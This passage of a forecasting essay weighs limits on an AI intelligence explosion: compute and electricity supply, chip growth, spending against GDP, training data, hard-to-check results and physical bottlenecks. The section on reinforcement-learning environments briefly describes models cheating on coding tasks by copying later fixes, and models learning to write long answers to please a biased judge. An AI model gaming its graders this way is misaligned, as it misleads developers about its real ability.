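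They took a small modern language model, removed its improvements one at a time, and measured how much more compute it then needed to perform as well. Most had less than a twofold effect. All the tested changes together, including the switch from an older design called an LSTM to the transformer, made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Adding published estimates for untested changes, such as better data, brought the total to about 76-fold. The 22,000-fold figure is about 290 times as large.

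The explanation Gundlach and colleagues give is that some inventions help more as training runs get larger. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest standard, but 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. If that trend continues up to the training runs of 2023, switching to an early kind of transformer had made training 352 times as efficient by then. Correcting how developers divided compute between bigger models and more data multiplied efficiency by another 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gain that the researchers could explain. For a tiny model, a decade of better methods may have made training only about 20 times as efficient.

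Some apparent progress in methods may therefore come from buying chips. A developer could use the same modern design every year, invent nothing, and only make its training runs bigger. Its methods would appear to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with an LSTM, but would show no improvement when compared with an ordinary transformer.

This could lower the return to research, since the usual estimate attributes all growth in efficiency to research effort. Cunningham and colleagues calculate from Gundlach and colleagues' results that the small-scale gain is about 1.5-fold a year. If progress on a fixed stock of chips were that slow, Cunningham and colleagues' figure for the return would fall from 1 to about 0.37.

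Cunningham and colleagues write the extreme case, in which better methods stop helping until a company buys more chips, as

capability = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*

where *A* is the quality of methods and *T* is training compute. If *T* stays at 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* any further does nothing. But researchers who were short of chips would have reason to look for methods that suit small runs, as university groups already do to some extent.

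The study's largest model had 29 million parameters, tiny by today's standards, so the 352-fold figure depends on a long extrapolation. LSTMs might have done better with more careful tuning, though the two big changes would still account for most of the explained gain if the measured difference between the trends were off by a quarter in either direction. But two inventions are a small sample, and the study stops in 2023, before developers began to rely on reinforcement learning. It shows that much past progress depended on scale, but it is weaker evidence of what researchers would find if they couldn't get more chips.

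### Getting more from the same chips

People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that a large AI workforce would find ways to need less compute, such as using small experiments to predict what will happen in large models. Such predictions have a mixed record. The Muon optimizer carried over from a small model to very large ones, but the Anthropic agents' method for supervising a stronger model did not carry over cleanly.

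Results from small experiments can mislead when extrapolated to larger models. In 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan, who later co-founded Anthropic, used a series of training runs to derive a rule for dividing compute between model size and data, but the rule allotted too little to data. A DeepMind team corrected it two years later, and other researchers then traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models in the original study. The error mattered little at the scale Kaplan's team had tested, but it mattered more as models got larger.

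Gundlach and colleagues' results are more encouraging on this point than their conclusion suggests. The transformer's growing advantage was already visible in models with fewer than 30 million parameters, so researchers can sometimes tell from the trend across several small runs that a method will help more at scale. This trend was easier to spot because everyone already knew that the transformer worked better at scale. Josephson found in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at scale tend to need the most compute to discover and confirm. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could work on better ways to extrapolate from small runs, but nobody has shown that it can find them.

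There is better evidence that AI can choose experiments well. Halving the number of tests needed to find an improvement is as good as doubling the number of chips, and in Jaffe and Sherburn's test, Claude Opus 5.5 used less than half as much chip time as the best human experts. But those experiments were small and quickly scored, so they are weak evidence of how well AI would choose between experiments that each take thousands of chips for a week, where the possible savings are largest.

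If AI makes all software twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments as well as twice as many AI researchers. Labour and compute then grow together, so it no longer matters how well one can replace the other. But this holds only if experiments can stay the same size. Developers would also use the more efficient software to build a larger frontier model, and a test at that model's scale would take as much chip time as before.

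The 2026 evidence on efficient code is modest. Cunningham and colleagues describe a July METR study in which an agent tried to speed up the small model from the public contest. The agent found the early gains cheaply, but its progress roughly stopped after a few thousand dollars, while people kept finding improvements for about $2,500 per 1% of extra speed. The agent's results came from a single run, and newer models would probably get further before stalling.

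Reducing wasted chip time may be an easier way to get more experiments from the same chips. Denain and Wu note that experiments use chips less efficiently than final training runs do, because jobs fail and chips sit idle between runs while people look for the fault. AI agents are already good at fixing these failures. At OpenAI, attendance has fallen at several teams' office hours for researchers with broken experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. But the possible gain is limited, because chips that sit idle half the time can at most do twice as much work.

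The number of AI chips is growing quickly, though all these replies assume it is fixed. By Epoch AI's count, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Even if researchers could do nothing useful without more experiments, research would continue at a pace that depended on how fast companies could get more chips.

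## Electricity, chips and money

To add compute, a company needs factories to make the chips, power to run them and investors to pay for them. People who think physical limits will prevent a singularity usually have one of these in mind, but they can mean three different things by it:

- Limits *stop* progress. Once companies run short of power, chips or money, AI hardly gets any better.
- Limits *slow* progress. Companies keep adding compute, but at a lower rate, and AI improves at a lower rate too.
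- Limits set a *ceiling*. AI can't improve forever, but it might still improve very quickly on the way up.

Physical limits almost certainly put a ceiling on AI growth, since a finite planet can't run infinitely many chips. But this barely weakens the case for an intelligence explosion, because almost nobody who expects one thinks that anything will literally become infinite. The disagreement is about whether limits will stop or slow progress within the next several years.

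### Electricity

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The November 2026 edition of the IEA's yearly *World Energy Outlook* projects that they will use roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

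The world as a whole can generate that much. It used 28,600 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, so data centres took about 1.7%. Data centres would need another 515 TWh by 2030. The IEA expects total world demand to grow by 2,100 TWh, about four times as much, in the two years to 2027.

The electricity shortage is local and mostly means delays. 东方财富网's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026) reports from the outlook that fewer than 100 large AI projects would together draw 50 gigawatts, about as much as the United Kingdom's peak demand. In some of the main growth markets, the planned data centres would need more power than the area's current peak demand. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026) says plans far exceed what the grid can support in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland.

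The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) charts six bottlenecks on a scale of two to six years. Four involve electricity (gas turbines, transformers, grid connections and new transmission lines), and two involve chips (memory and advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory).

Some American developers want to avoid the wait for a grid connection by building their own gas power stations. But turbine makers' order books are full for three years, according to Rystad Energy's *Renewables and Power Outlook 2026* (2026). The IEA calculates that a site relying on its own gas plant also needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than it uses, because the power demand of AI workloads swings sharply and the supply must not fail. Satellite images indicate that developers have begun clearing land or building at only about a fifth of these projects.

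Rystad Energy, a consultancy, reviewed the announced data centres one by one and concluded that over half of their planned power capacity is unlikely to be built by 2035. It blames grid queues, slow equipment deliveries and permits. The shortfall overstates the effect of these obstacles, because announcing a data centre is much cheaper than building one and some of the plans would have been dropped anyway.

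The largest site gives a sense of scale. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the computing equipment at Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, at 946 megawatts in September. If it ran at full power all year, it would use

946 MW × 8,760 hours ≈ 8.3 TWh

before cooling. That is about 1.7% of what all data centres used in 2025, and 0.03% of the world's electricity. The world now generates enough for more than 3,000 such sites.

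The growth rate is a bigger problem than the present size. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If that continued, in just under five years one site would use as much electricity as all data centres do today, and in just under ten it would use as much as the whole world does today. This rate of growth therefore has to end within a decade, and probably much sooner, even though electricity is not scarce worldwide today.

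### Chips

Growth in the supply of AI chips has already slowed once. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that it has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since then, but they are not statistically significant. They may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips, which had not yet appeared in the company's sales figures for the quarter ending in July. By contrast, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second, according to Epoch AI. The third-quarter shipments equalled the computing power of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips.

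Training runs have grown faster than chip supply. The computation used to train notable models has risen about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. If that rate continues while chip supply grows 2.5-fold a year, the largest runs' share of the world's AI chips would rise 1.7-fold a year, or 15-fold in five years. If the largest run used 1% of all chips today, the largest run in five years would need 15%, and companies also need chips to run experiments and serve customers.

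There is still room for a few years of this. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest public estimate of training compute, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ calculations. An H100 can do perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second in training, so 300,000 of them could finish that run in three months. That is only 15% of what Broadcom shipped in one quarter. Larger runs may exist, since many of the newest leading models have no public estimate.

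Memory may be the tightest constraint in the short run. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and the IEA expects the current shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

China has abundant energy but still lacks compute. Huawei makes far fewer AI chips than Nvidia, and Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Since 2022, about 10% of the world's AI compute has gone to China and 72% to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*.

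The world's capacity to run AI agents has grown faster than its raw computing power. In the year to mid-2026, that capacity grew 4.6-fold while computing power grew 2.6-fold, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Most of the difference comes from newer chips. How fast a model runs depends heavily on how quickly a chip can move data in and out of memory, and a new chip can improve more at that than at arithmetic.

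If both rates lasted two years, a company that kept its share of the world's chips could run 21 times as many automated researchers but would have only about seven times as much computing power for their experiments. Epoch AI expects the faster rate to slow. The automated researchers also have to compete with paying customers for computing power. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that customers' demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

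### More work from each unit of electricity

Computing can grow even when electricity is limited, because new chips do more with each watt. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing at one site has doubled every seven months, and the record for power every ten months. Computing therefore grew 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, so computing per watt rose about 1.4-fold a year. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI's power capacity tripled in 2024 and again in 2025 while its computing power grew about fourfold a year, which implies that its computing per watt rose by about a third each year.

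At that rate, a company with no way to get more electricity could still double its compute about every two and a half years by replacing old chips. That would be a severe slowdown for OpenAI, which has been doubling its compute every six months.

The IEA expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030. If computing per watt also rises by a third each year, or about fourfold over the five years, total AI compute would grow about 13-fold, compared with almost 100-fold at the recent rate of 2.5-fold a year. Compute would then double a little over half as often as it does now.

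That result depends heavily on chip efficiency. In 2025, AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity than the year before, while the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled by Epoch AI's estimate. Together, those figures imply that computing per watt doubled in a year. If it kept doubling every year until 2030, tripling the electricity would let compute grow nearly 100-fold, with no slowdown. The IEA and Epoch AI don't count the same sites, so part of the doubling may not be real. Still, the electricity projection alone can't establish that power will slow the growth of compute.

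Software also saves energy. Energy use per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, a rate the IEA calls unprecedented in the history of energy. If short AI answers replaced every ordinary internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under half of what Colossus 2 could use. Total use keeps rising because companies have used the savings to run reasoning, video and agents, which can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a short text answer.

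The amount of work AI does with its electricity matters more to the question of limits than the amount of electricity it uses. If energy per task fell tenfold in a year when AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity, they could do about 15 times as much of the same work. There is also no known reason why intelligence should need enormous amounts of power. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so Colossus 2 draws as much power as 47 million brains. Nobody knows how to build a machine as efficient as the brain, but the brain shows that today's machines are far from the physical limit.

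### Running out of GDP

The financial version of the physical-limits claim is that AI will "run out of GDP". Anthropic's spending on compute gives a simple example. It has grown about fourfold a year and now runs at nearly $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At the same pace it would reach:

- $160 billion a year in 2027
- $640 billion in 2028
- $2.6 trillion in 2029
- $10 trillion in 2030
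- $41 trillion in 2031, which is more than the whole US economy now produces in a year.

One fast-growing company is an extreme case, since it could keep growing for a while by taking chips from others, but the same calculation for the whole industry gives a similar result. Investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, up from 0.7%, according to Epoch AI. The IEA expects the largest technology companies to raise their capital spending by 75% this year. If AI investment kept growing at that pace while the economy grew 5% a year before inflation, it would pass 10% of GDP in four years and reach 18% in five. That is not far below the share of GDP the United States now invests in everything, including houses, roads and factories.

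The argument is right that growth in spending has to fall towards the growth rate of the economy, and the calculations suggest this must happen by the early 2030s. But this limits only spending, and compute also gets cheaper. If a dollar buys twice as much computing every seventeen months, the rate Kurzweil gives for recent decades, flat spending would still buy 1.6 times as much compute each year as the year before. Spending could also keep growing quickly if AI made the economy grow much faster, so that AI revenue paid for more chips, but productivity figures show no sign of that yet.

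Money could become a problem well before AI spending approaches the size of the economy. According to Epoch AI, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were on course to spend more on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 than their operations brought in. To cover the gap, they would have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares, which makes construction depend on investors' willingness to fund it. However, an August Epoch AI study of Anthropic concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more frontier compute, and in September Rystad Energy described capital as abundant.

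Both judgements came before a bad November for technology shares. The Nasdaq 100 lost about $1.8 trillion in value after the US elections, according to *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026). The same newsletter cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that businesses' spending on AI barely grew in August and September, even though they used more of it.

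Falling prices help to explain how usage can rise without much more revenue. The price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than that of any other transformative technology in history, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Linford gives Epoch AI's figure for the fall, about thirteenfold a year. Buyers get more capability from a fixed budget, but a company with chips to pay for can keep its revenue level only if customers buy about thirteen times as much of the same service each year or move to more expensive models.

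### What slower growth in compute would do

A slowdown in compute matters only as much as AI progress depends on compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate that effect for METR's time horizons. They assume that a model's horizon depends on its effective compute. They also assume that better methods come only from experiments, and that each improvement makes the next one harder to find. After a while, methods then improve at a rate proportional to the growth of experiment compute. This gives

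growth of time horizon = *s* × (1 + *r*) × growth of compute

where *s* is how strongly the horizon responds to training compute, and *r* is how strongly methods respond to experiment compute. Their values are about 0.45 and 0.95, which makes the multiplier roughly 0.9. Each doubling of compute therefore brings nearly one doubling of the time horizon. About half of that comes directly from bigger training runs and the rest from the methods that extra experiments uncover. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon.

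To check part of this, Whitfill and colleagues compared AI models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same training methods. Time horizons rose with training compute much as the model requires, though the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest AI models. The researchers call this evidence limited.

They then used OpenAI's 2025 forecast of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Later milestones are delayed most because a slowdown in 2028 can't affect anything that happens before it. If the levelling off in the largest models is real, the delays get longer, and a one-week horizon at 50% reliability would come seven years late instead of two.

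The projected dates are outdated because they assume that time horizons double every seven months, while Tadepalli's more recent figure for the doubling time is 131 days. The proportional rule may still hold. If it does, time horizons would grow a little over half as fast with a 13-fold rise in compute by 2030 as with a 100-fold rise.

The weakest assumption is that experiments are the only input to better methods. Adding human researchers as an input barely changes the result: halving the growth of compute still cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45%. Adding AI systems that do research could change it much more. Whitfill and colleagues say that their model excludes an explosion driven by software alone and would stop being accurate if one began. The model can therefore be used to estimate how a compute slowdown would affect AI progress of the present kind, but not as evidence against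 an explosion that it excludes by assumption.

### Local opposition and the November votes

Developers with money and chips still need somewhere to build data centres, and local residents increasingly object because they worry about electricity bills, the environment and jobs. The IEA expects carbon emissions from data centres to rise 70% by 2030 (Kitson, 2026, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*).

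A new data centre can push up electricity prices where power is already tight, because the utility has to build more plants and lines. But the IEA points out that where there is spare capacity, a large and steady customer can lower prices by sharing the fixed costs of the grid.

In the US elections of November 2026, candidates of both parties campaigned on utility bills that voters blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures, according to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026). Within days of the elections, Senator Bernie Sanders and newly elected Democrats called for a national moratorium on data centres, Linford reports, and protesters broke into a Microsoft building site in Amsterdam.

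Duke Energy kept its $103 billion investment plan, which relies heavily on gas, and the Texas grid company Oncor planned to raise its spending by about 20%. Local refusals mostly delay a project or move it elsewhere. A national moratorium in the United States would be far more serious, because nearly three quarters of the world's new AI compute has gone there. Even so, it would only stop companies from adding sites in the country. They could keep running their existing chips and replace them with better ones.

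### Better software on the chips that exist

The main reply to all these limits is that better software can improve AI on existing chips, without waiting for new power stations.

This reply is partly right, whatever one thinks about an intelligence explosion, because efficiency gains have been large. Whitfill and colleagues estimate from time horizons that algorithmic efficiency has risen about 3.5-fold a year, though the data would fit anything from about 2-fold to 37-fold. But developers made those gains while their compute was growing rapidly, and in the model just described, that growth sustained the gains.

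Suppose the efficiency of AI methods is tripling every year when the supply of chips freezes. From then on, efficiency rises by the same amount each year, because every improvement makes the next one proportionally harder to find. Methods would be 2.1 times as efficient after one year and 6.5 times as efficient after five, compared with 243 times after five years if the tripling had continued. AI would still be improving, but by a smaller proportion each year.

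The reply needs stronger assumptions to show that progress can *accelerate* on a fixed stock of chips. AI researchers must be able to make up for the missing experiments, their methods must work without larger training runs, and the research loop must be strong enough to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is still too weak but getting stronger. They also note that past algorithmic progress depended on compute, which power, capital or economic growth may constrain.

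### Which version the figures support

The claim that physical limits will stop AI progress has little support. Data centres use under 2% of the world's electricity, and computing per watt rises by at least a third a year. Even with a complete freeze on new chips, better methods would bring some progress.

There is much better evidence that limits will slow the growth of compute. Spending can't quadruple every year into the 2030s, the largest sites can't keep doubling their power every ten months for another decade, and equipment shortages are already delaying projects. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* says that physical bottlenecks limit how fast data centres can expand in the near term. A clear slowdown is most likely between about 2028 and the early 2030s, although more efficient chips could postpone it. AI progress will then slow too if it still depends on compute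 as it has so far.

None of this rules out a software-driven explosion before then. In Chan and colleagues' central case, software improves through nine doublings in about 17 months once AI does all AI research. That is shorter than the two to six years on the IEA's chart of bottlenecks, so companies would have to rely mostly on chips and power they had already secured. The supply of new power stations would then matter much less than how far good research can replace experiments.

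## Data, results that are hard to check, and work in the physical world

More chips help only if a model has something to learn from. In pretraining, a language model learns mostly from text that people wrote, and the amount they write doesn't multiply every year. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress. They add that people may struggle to write useful examples for a system that is already better than they are.

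### How much of the progress came from data

A shortage of text would slow AI progress most if better text has produced most of the gains so far. Forecasters usually measure algorithmic efficiency as whatever improvement extra compute can't explain. But that improvement also includes the effect of better training data, so "algorithmic progress" is probably "a bit of a misnomer", according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

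The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that data accounts for a large part of algorithmic progress. He notes that Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has practically the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs vastly better. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on huge amounts of artificial maths, code and multiple-choice questions, while Llama 2's training data was mostly ordinary web pages. Millidge compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have drilled it for an exam since birth. Llama 2 would probably still do better on questions about obscure web pages, such as old forum posts, but the standard tests don't cover them.

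If he is right, benchmark scores overstate models' general ability, and further progress might depend on paying experts to write down what they know, one skill at a time. Millidge thinks this would be slow and very expensive, and doubts it could suddenly lead to superintelligence. He admits he has no detailed evidence, and proposes testing his idea by training an old and a new model design on both old and new data, with the same compute.

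Dwarkesh Patel's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports a test of this kind. The researchers took one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on the combinations. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, while switching recipes cut it 3.7-fold. Changing both cut it about 15-fold, or 1.57-fold a year. If the two improvements were independent, the total would be about 44-fold (12 × 3.7), so they partly overlap.

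This supports Millidge, but only for small models. The largest run used 10¹⁹ calculations, and the public estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about 94 million times that. The researchers suspect that small models gain the most from carefully chosen text because they have little capacity to spare for low-quality text. They also think better designs mattered mainly because they made huge training runs possible, which a small test can't show. Data's share of progress at the leading companies is therefore probably lower than the test implies, though nobody outside those companies has measured it.

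Most of the newer text collections are better selections from the same copy of the web. A developer who has picked out the best pages gains little by picking again, so this source of progress will run out. Until then, AI agents could speed up that progress. Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to Patel's team that automated researchers could test changes to the data, for example by training models on different selections and comparing the results.

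### Practice instead of reading

Developers can get around the shortage of text with reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts at problems. For most work more complicated than a maths problem, the model also needs somewhere to practise, called a reinforcement learning environment.

*State of RL envs*, by Barber and Denain, describes how companies build these environments, based on interviews with 18 people in the industry. One example is a copy of the Airbnb website with realistic listings. The model's task is to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in some city on certain dates. The model navigates the site by clicking and typing, and a program called a grader compares its answer with the right one.

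The model learns from the difference between attempts that succeed and attempts that fail, so it learns nothing from a task it always passes or always fails. Builders prefer tasks that the model passes at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, and they may retire a task once the model passes it about 70% of the time. They also have to stop the model from cheating. On a coding task, for example, it might look up a later version of the code and copy the fix.

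A copy of a website for training AI costs about $20,000, and a good replica of a complex product such as the office chat program Slack can cost $300,000. Each task typically costs another $200 to $2,000 to write. Training on a task uses about $2,400 of compute, so a badly made task can waste more money on compute than it cost to write. Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, which would buy half a million tasks at $2,000 each.

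AI now builds some training environments itself, with mixed results. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) reports that when a language model wrote practice websites without further checks, only 48.6% of the tasks could be completed. Models trained on these sites did poorly because many of their failures came from the broken sites rather than their own mistakes. They did much better when trained on sites that had passed a thorough check.

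*AutoGym* (2026) describes a system that avoids some of these faults by specifying the valid solutions and the checks before building the environment around them. In *SPADE* (2026), one model designs environments while another learns in them. Both keep training, so the tasks stay near the limit of what the learner can do.

These research prototypes weaken the data objection, because if AI can write exercises, experts don't have to write them all. Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect better filtering of web text to give a one-time boost, while the data for later stages of training may be easier to expand and automate. But each environment still needs a grader, and whoever writes it has to know what a good answer looks like, which in many jobs is the hardest part.

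### What a computer can check

Formal proofs are nearly ideal training material because a program can check them definitively, using little compute, and persuasive wording doesn't affect the result. If each check takes ten seconds, one machine can run about three million a year.

The results of a business decision are hard to check. Suppose a company asks an AI system whether to open a branch in a new city. The profits take years to arrive and depend on the economy and on competitors. The company also never learns what would have happened if it had not opened the branch, so it gets a single result that doesn't clearly show whether the advice was good.

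A clinical trial can have a clear measure of success and still be slow. By the usual statistical standards, researchers need about 3,100 patients to distinguish a drug that cures 55% of patients from one that cures 50%. If an AI system designed a drug that cured 70%, they would need only about 180 patients, but if the trial required two years of follow-up for each patient, it would still take at least two years.

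This difference helps explain why AI went so far in mathematics while much other work changed little. Developers are trying to narrow the gap. Brown (2026), *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards*, a talk by a researcher at Prime Intellect, describes methods that include using a second model as a judge and giving it a written list of criteria. Such judges are unreliable. *AutoGym* notes that they favour answers for their length or position in a list, and that they score inconsistently. A model trained against a judge that favours long answers will learn to write long answers.

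### Narrow and broad capability

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, only narrow capability, which helps improve AI algorithms, feeds back into AI research. Broad capability, which raises economic output, need not speed up with it.

Whether broad capability also speeds up depends on how strongly it responds to better algorithms, and on whether that response weakens:

growth of broad capability = *e* × growth of algorithmic efficiency

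Here *e* is the elasticity of broad capability with respect to efficiency. Suppose efficiency growth doubles from 20% to 40% a year while *e* falls from 0.5 to 0.2. Growth in broad capability then drops from 10% to 8% a year, even though AI research has become twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues think *e* could fall if practical work needs data that better algorithms can't replace.

Test results from 2026 show a gap of this sort. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard maths problems. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs, OpenAI reports 72.6%, at about 40 minutes a task. The two tests aren't equally hard, so the scores alone are weak evidence of a gap. But in November Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own office, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest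 scores on its capabilities index. None of the six met the standard it sets for an employee.

The gap may not last. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% on OSWorld 2.0 and took about 75 minutes a task, so office skills are improving too. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that a narrow system might discover how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning while people use it. Either discovery could quickly make AI better at practical work. They still think an acceleration in narrow capabilities alone is more likely in the near term.

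### Whether AI research is easy to check

The narrow loop can run only if computers can check the results of AI research. Chan and colleagues think they can check much of it. The work is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, and an agent can make a change, run a test and see whether the change sped up its own progress. AI companies can also train models on their detailed records of how their researchers work.

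The opposing case is that these measures work for small steps but not for choosing a research direction. A computer can time a piece of code, but no program can currently predict whether a new kind of model will matter in three years. In the *TASTE* test, models were much worse than experienced researchers at picking the better of two research proposals. GPT-6 also fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which have a clear measure of success and which experienced people can solve in hours or days.

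Poor judgement matters more when tests are expensive. Suppose one idea in a hundred works for an AI researcher with poor judgement and one in ten for a person with good judgement. If a test costs $1,000, the AI spends $100,000 on average for each success and the person spends $10,000, a small difference for a large company. If a fair test needs a $10 million training run, the AI spends $1 billion for each success and the person spends $100 million, so good judgement saves $900 million. AI can therefore do without much judgement when it tunes code, where tests are cheap, but not when it works on methods that only large runs can test.

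Companies can partly check a model's judgement, though, by asking it which of two experiments will turn out better, running both and training it on the result. According to Chan and colleagues, in some situations AI systems already predict more accurately than experts which research ideas will work. Someone still has to run the experiments, so this approach is easiest to use on the small ideas where judgement matters least.

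### The slowest essential task

Even if AI research accelerates, the rest of the economy may not keep up. Aghion, Jones and Jones argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017) that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

For example, if making a product takes ten one-hour tasks and machines make nine of them instant, the product takes one hour of work instead of ten. The same workers can then make ten times as much, provided they all switch to the last task. Improving the other nine tasks any further would not raise output, so another tenfold gain would have to come from speeding up the last one.

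If people can't switch, the gain depends on how easily one input can replace another, which is the σ from the argument about experiment compute. When machines supply a share *s* of the tasks without limit and the other inputs stay where they are, output rises by a factor of

(1 − *s*)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

for any σ between 0 and 1.

| Share of tasks that machines do without limit | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
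| 50% | 1.19 | 2 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 10 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 100 |

Charles Jones of Stanford, one of the three economists, calculated that replacing all cognitive labour would raise GDP by only 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). He counts cognitive labour as half of the economy's inputs, so his figure matches the table's result for a σ of 0.2. He offers the figure only as an illustration. In the ten-task example, making five tasks instant would double output if everyone moved to the other five, so the gain depends heavily on how easily people can change jobs.

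The argument has some historical support. The main example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) is the desktop computer, which has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s. Its users are not 100 million times more productive, because they still have to decide what to compute. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, engines and the internet.

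In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) built a model of the economy from this history. If AI continues the old pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In their extreme version, every industry automates as fast as the computer industry has, and incomes explode, but not until around 2060. These dates are very uncertain. The economists asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each year, and they call this measurement "heroic".

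The Bayesian Investor blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks and underestimates how general AI will be. The objection has some merit, because companies can sometimes redesign their work to avoid a slow task. Email, for example, made many letters unnecessary without making postal workers faster.

Aghion and his co-authors acknowledge that superintelligent AI might invent much faster ways to do physical work, but they doubt that this would remove every limit. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly, partly because the laws of physics cap their efficiency.

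Coey (2025) adds that total output can grow slowly while large parts of the economy change radically and living standards rise substantially. These replies make the size of the limit doubtful, but they don't show that there is no limit. The argument is much stronger against a sudden jump in GDP than against an explosion in AI research, which involves far less physical work.

### Experiments, adoption and robots

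Some physical work takes a fixed time. AI may reduce the number of experiments a project needs, but it can't shorten an experiment that has to run for a year. Suppose a project needs five rounds of year-long experiments, each followed by a year of analysis. If AI makes the analysis instant, the project takes five years instead of ten. If AI also chooses experiments so well that two rounds are enough, it takes two years.

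Chan and colleagues give an example of how this affects safety. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient.

Long training runs also slow AI research. Companies can avoid some of the wait by repeatedly improving the same model after pretraining, though nobody knows how much a model can improve this way.

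Adoption takes time as well. In a February 2026 talk, Jones noted that electricity and computers changed the economy over about 50 years. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, published in 2026. Nine in ten said AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

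Jones also recalls that in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because their job involves much more than reading scans.

Better robots would ease the physical limit, because machines could do more of the slow work. Carmakers are trying out humanoid robots in their factories, and language models can plan a robot's actions and direct it through simple commands.

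Factory robots must be very reliable, because small failure rates add up over many steps. If a robot succeeded at each step 96% of the time and failures were independent, it would get through 17 steps without a mistake only about half the time. Simulation should help improve reliability, because many copies of a simulated robot can practise at once and a computer can check whether each one picked up the part. But results from simulation don't always carry over to real factories, where parts slip and sensors get dirty.

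Once robots are reliable, their number will limit how much they can do. A company can send better software to all its robots in a day, but to double the number of robots it needs more motors, batteries and factory space. Robots could eventually do much of that manufacturing, which would give physical production its own feedback loop, though a slower one than software has.

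## What forecasters expect, and whether developers will choose to slow down

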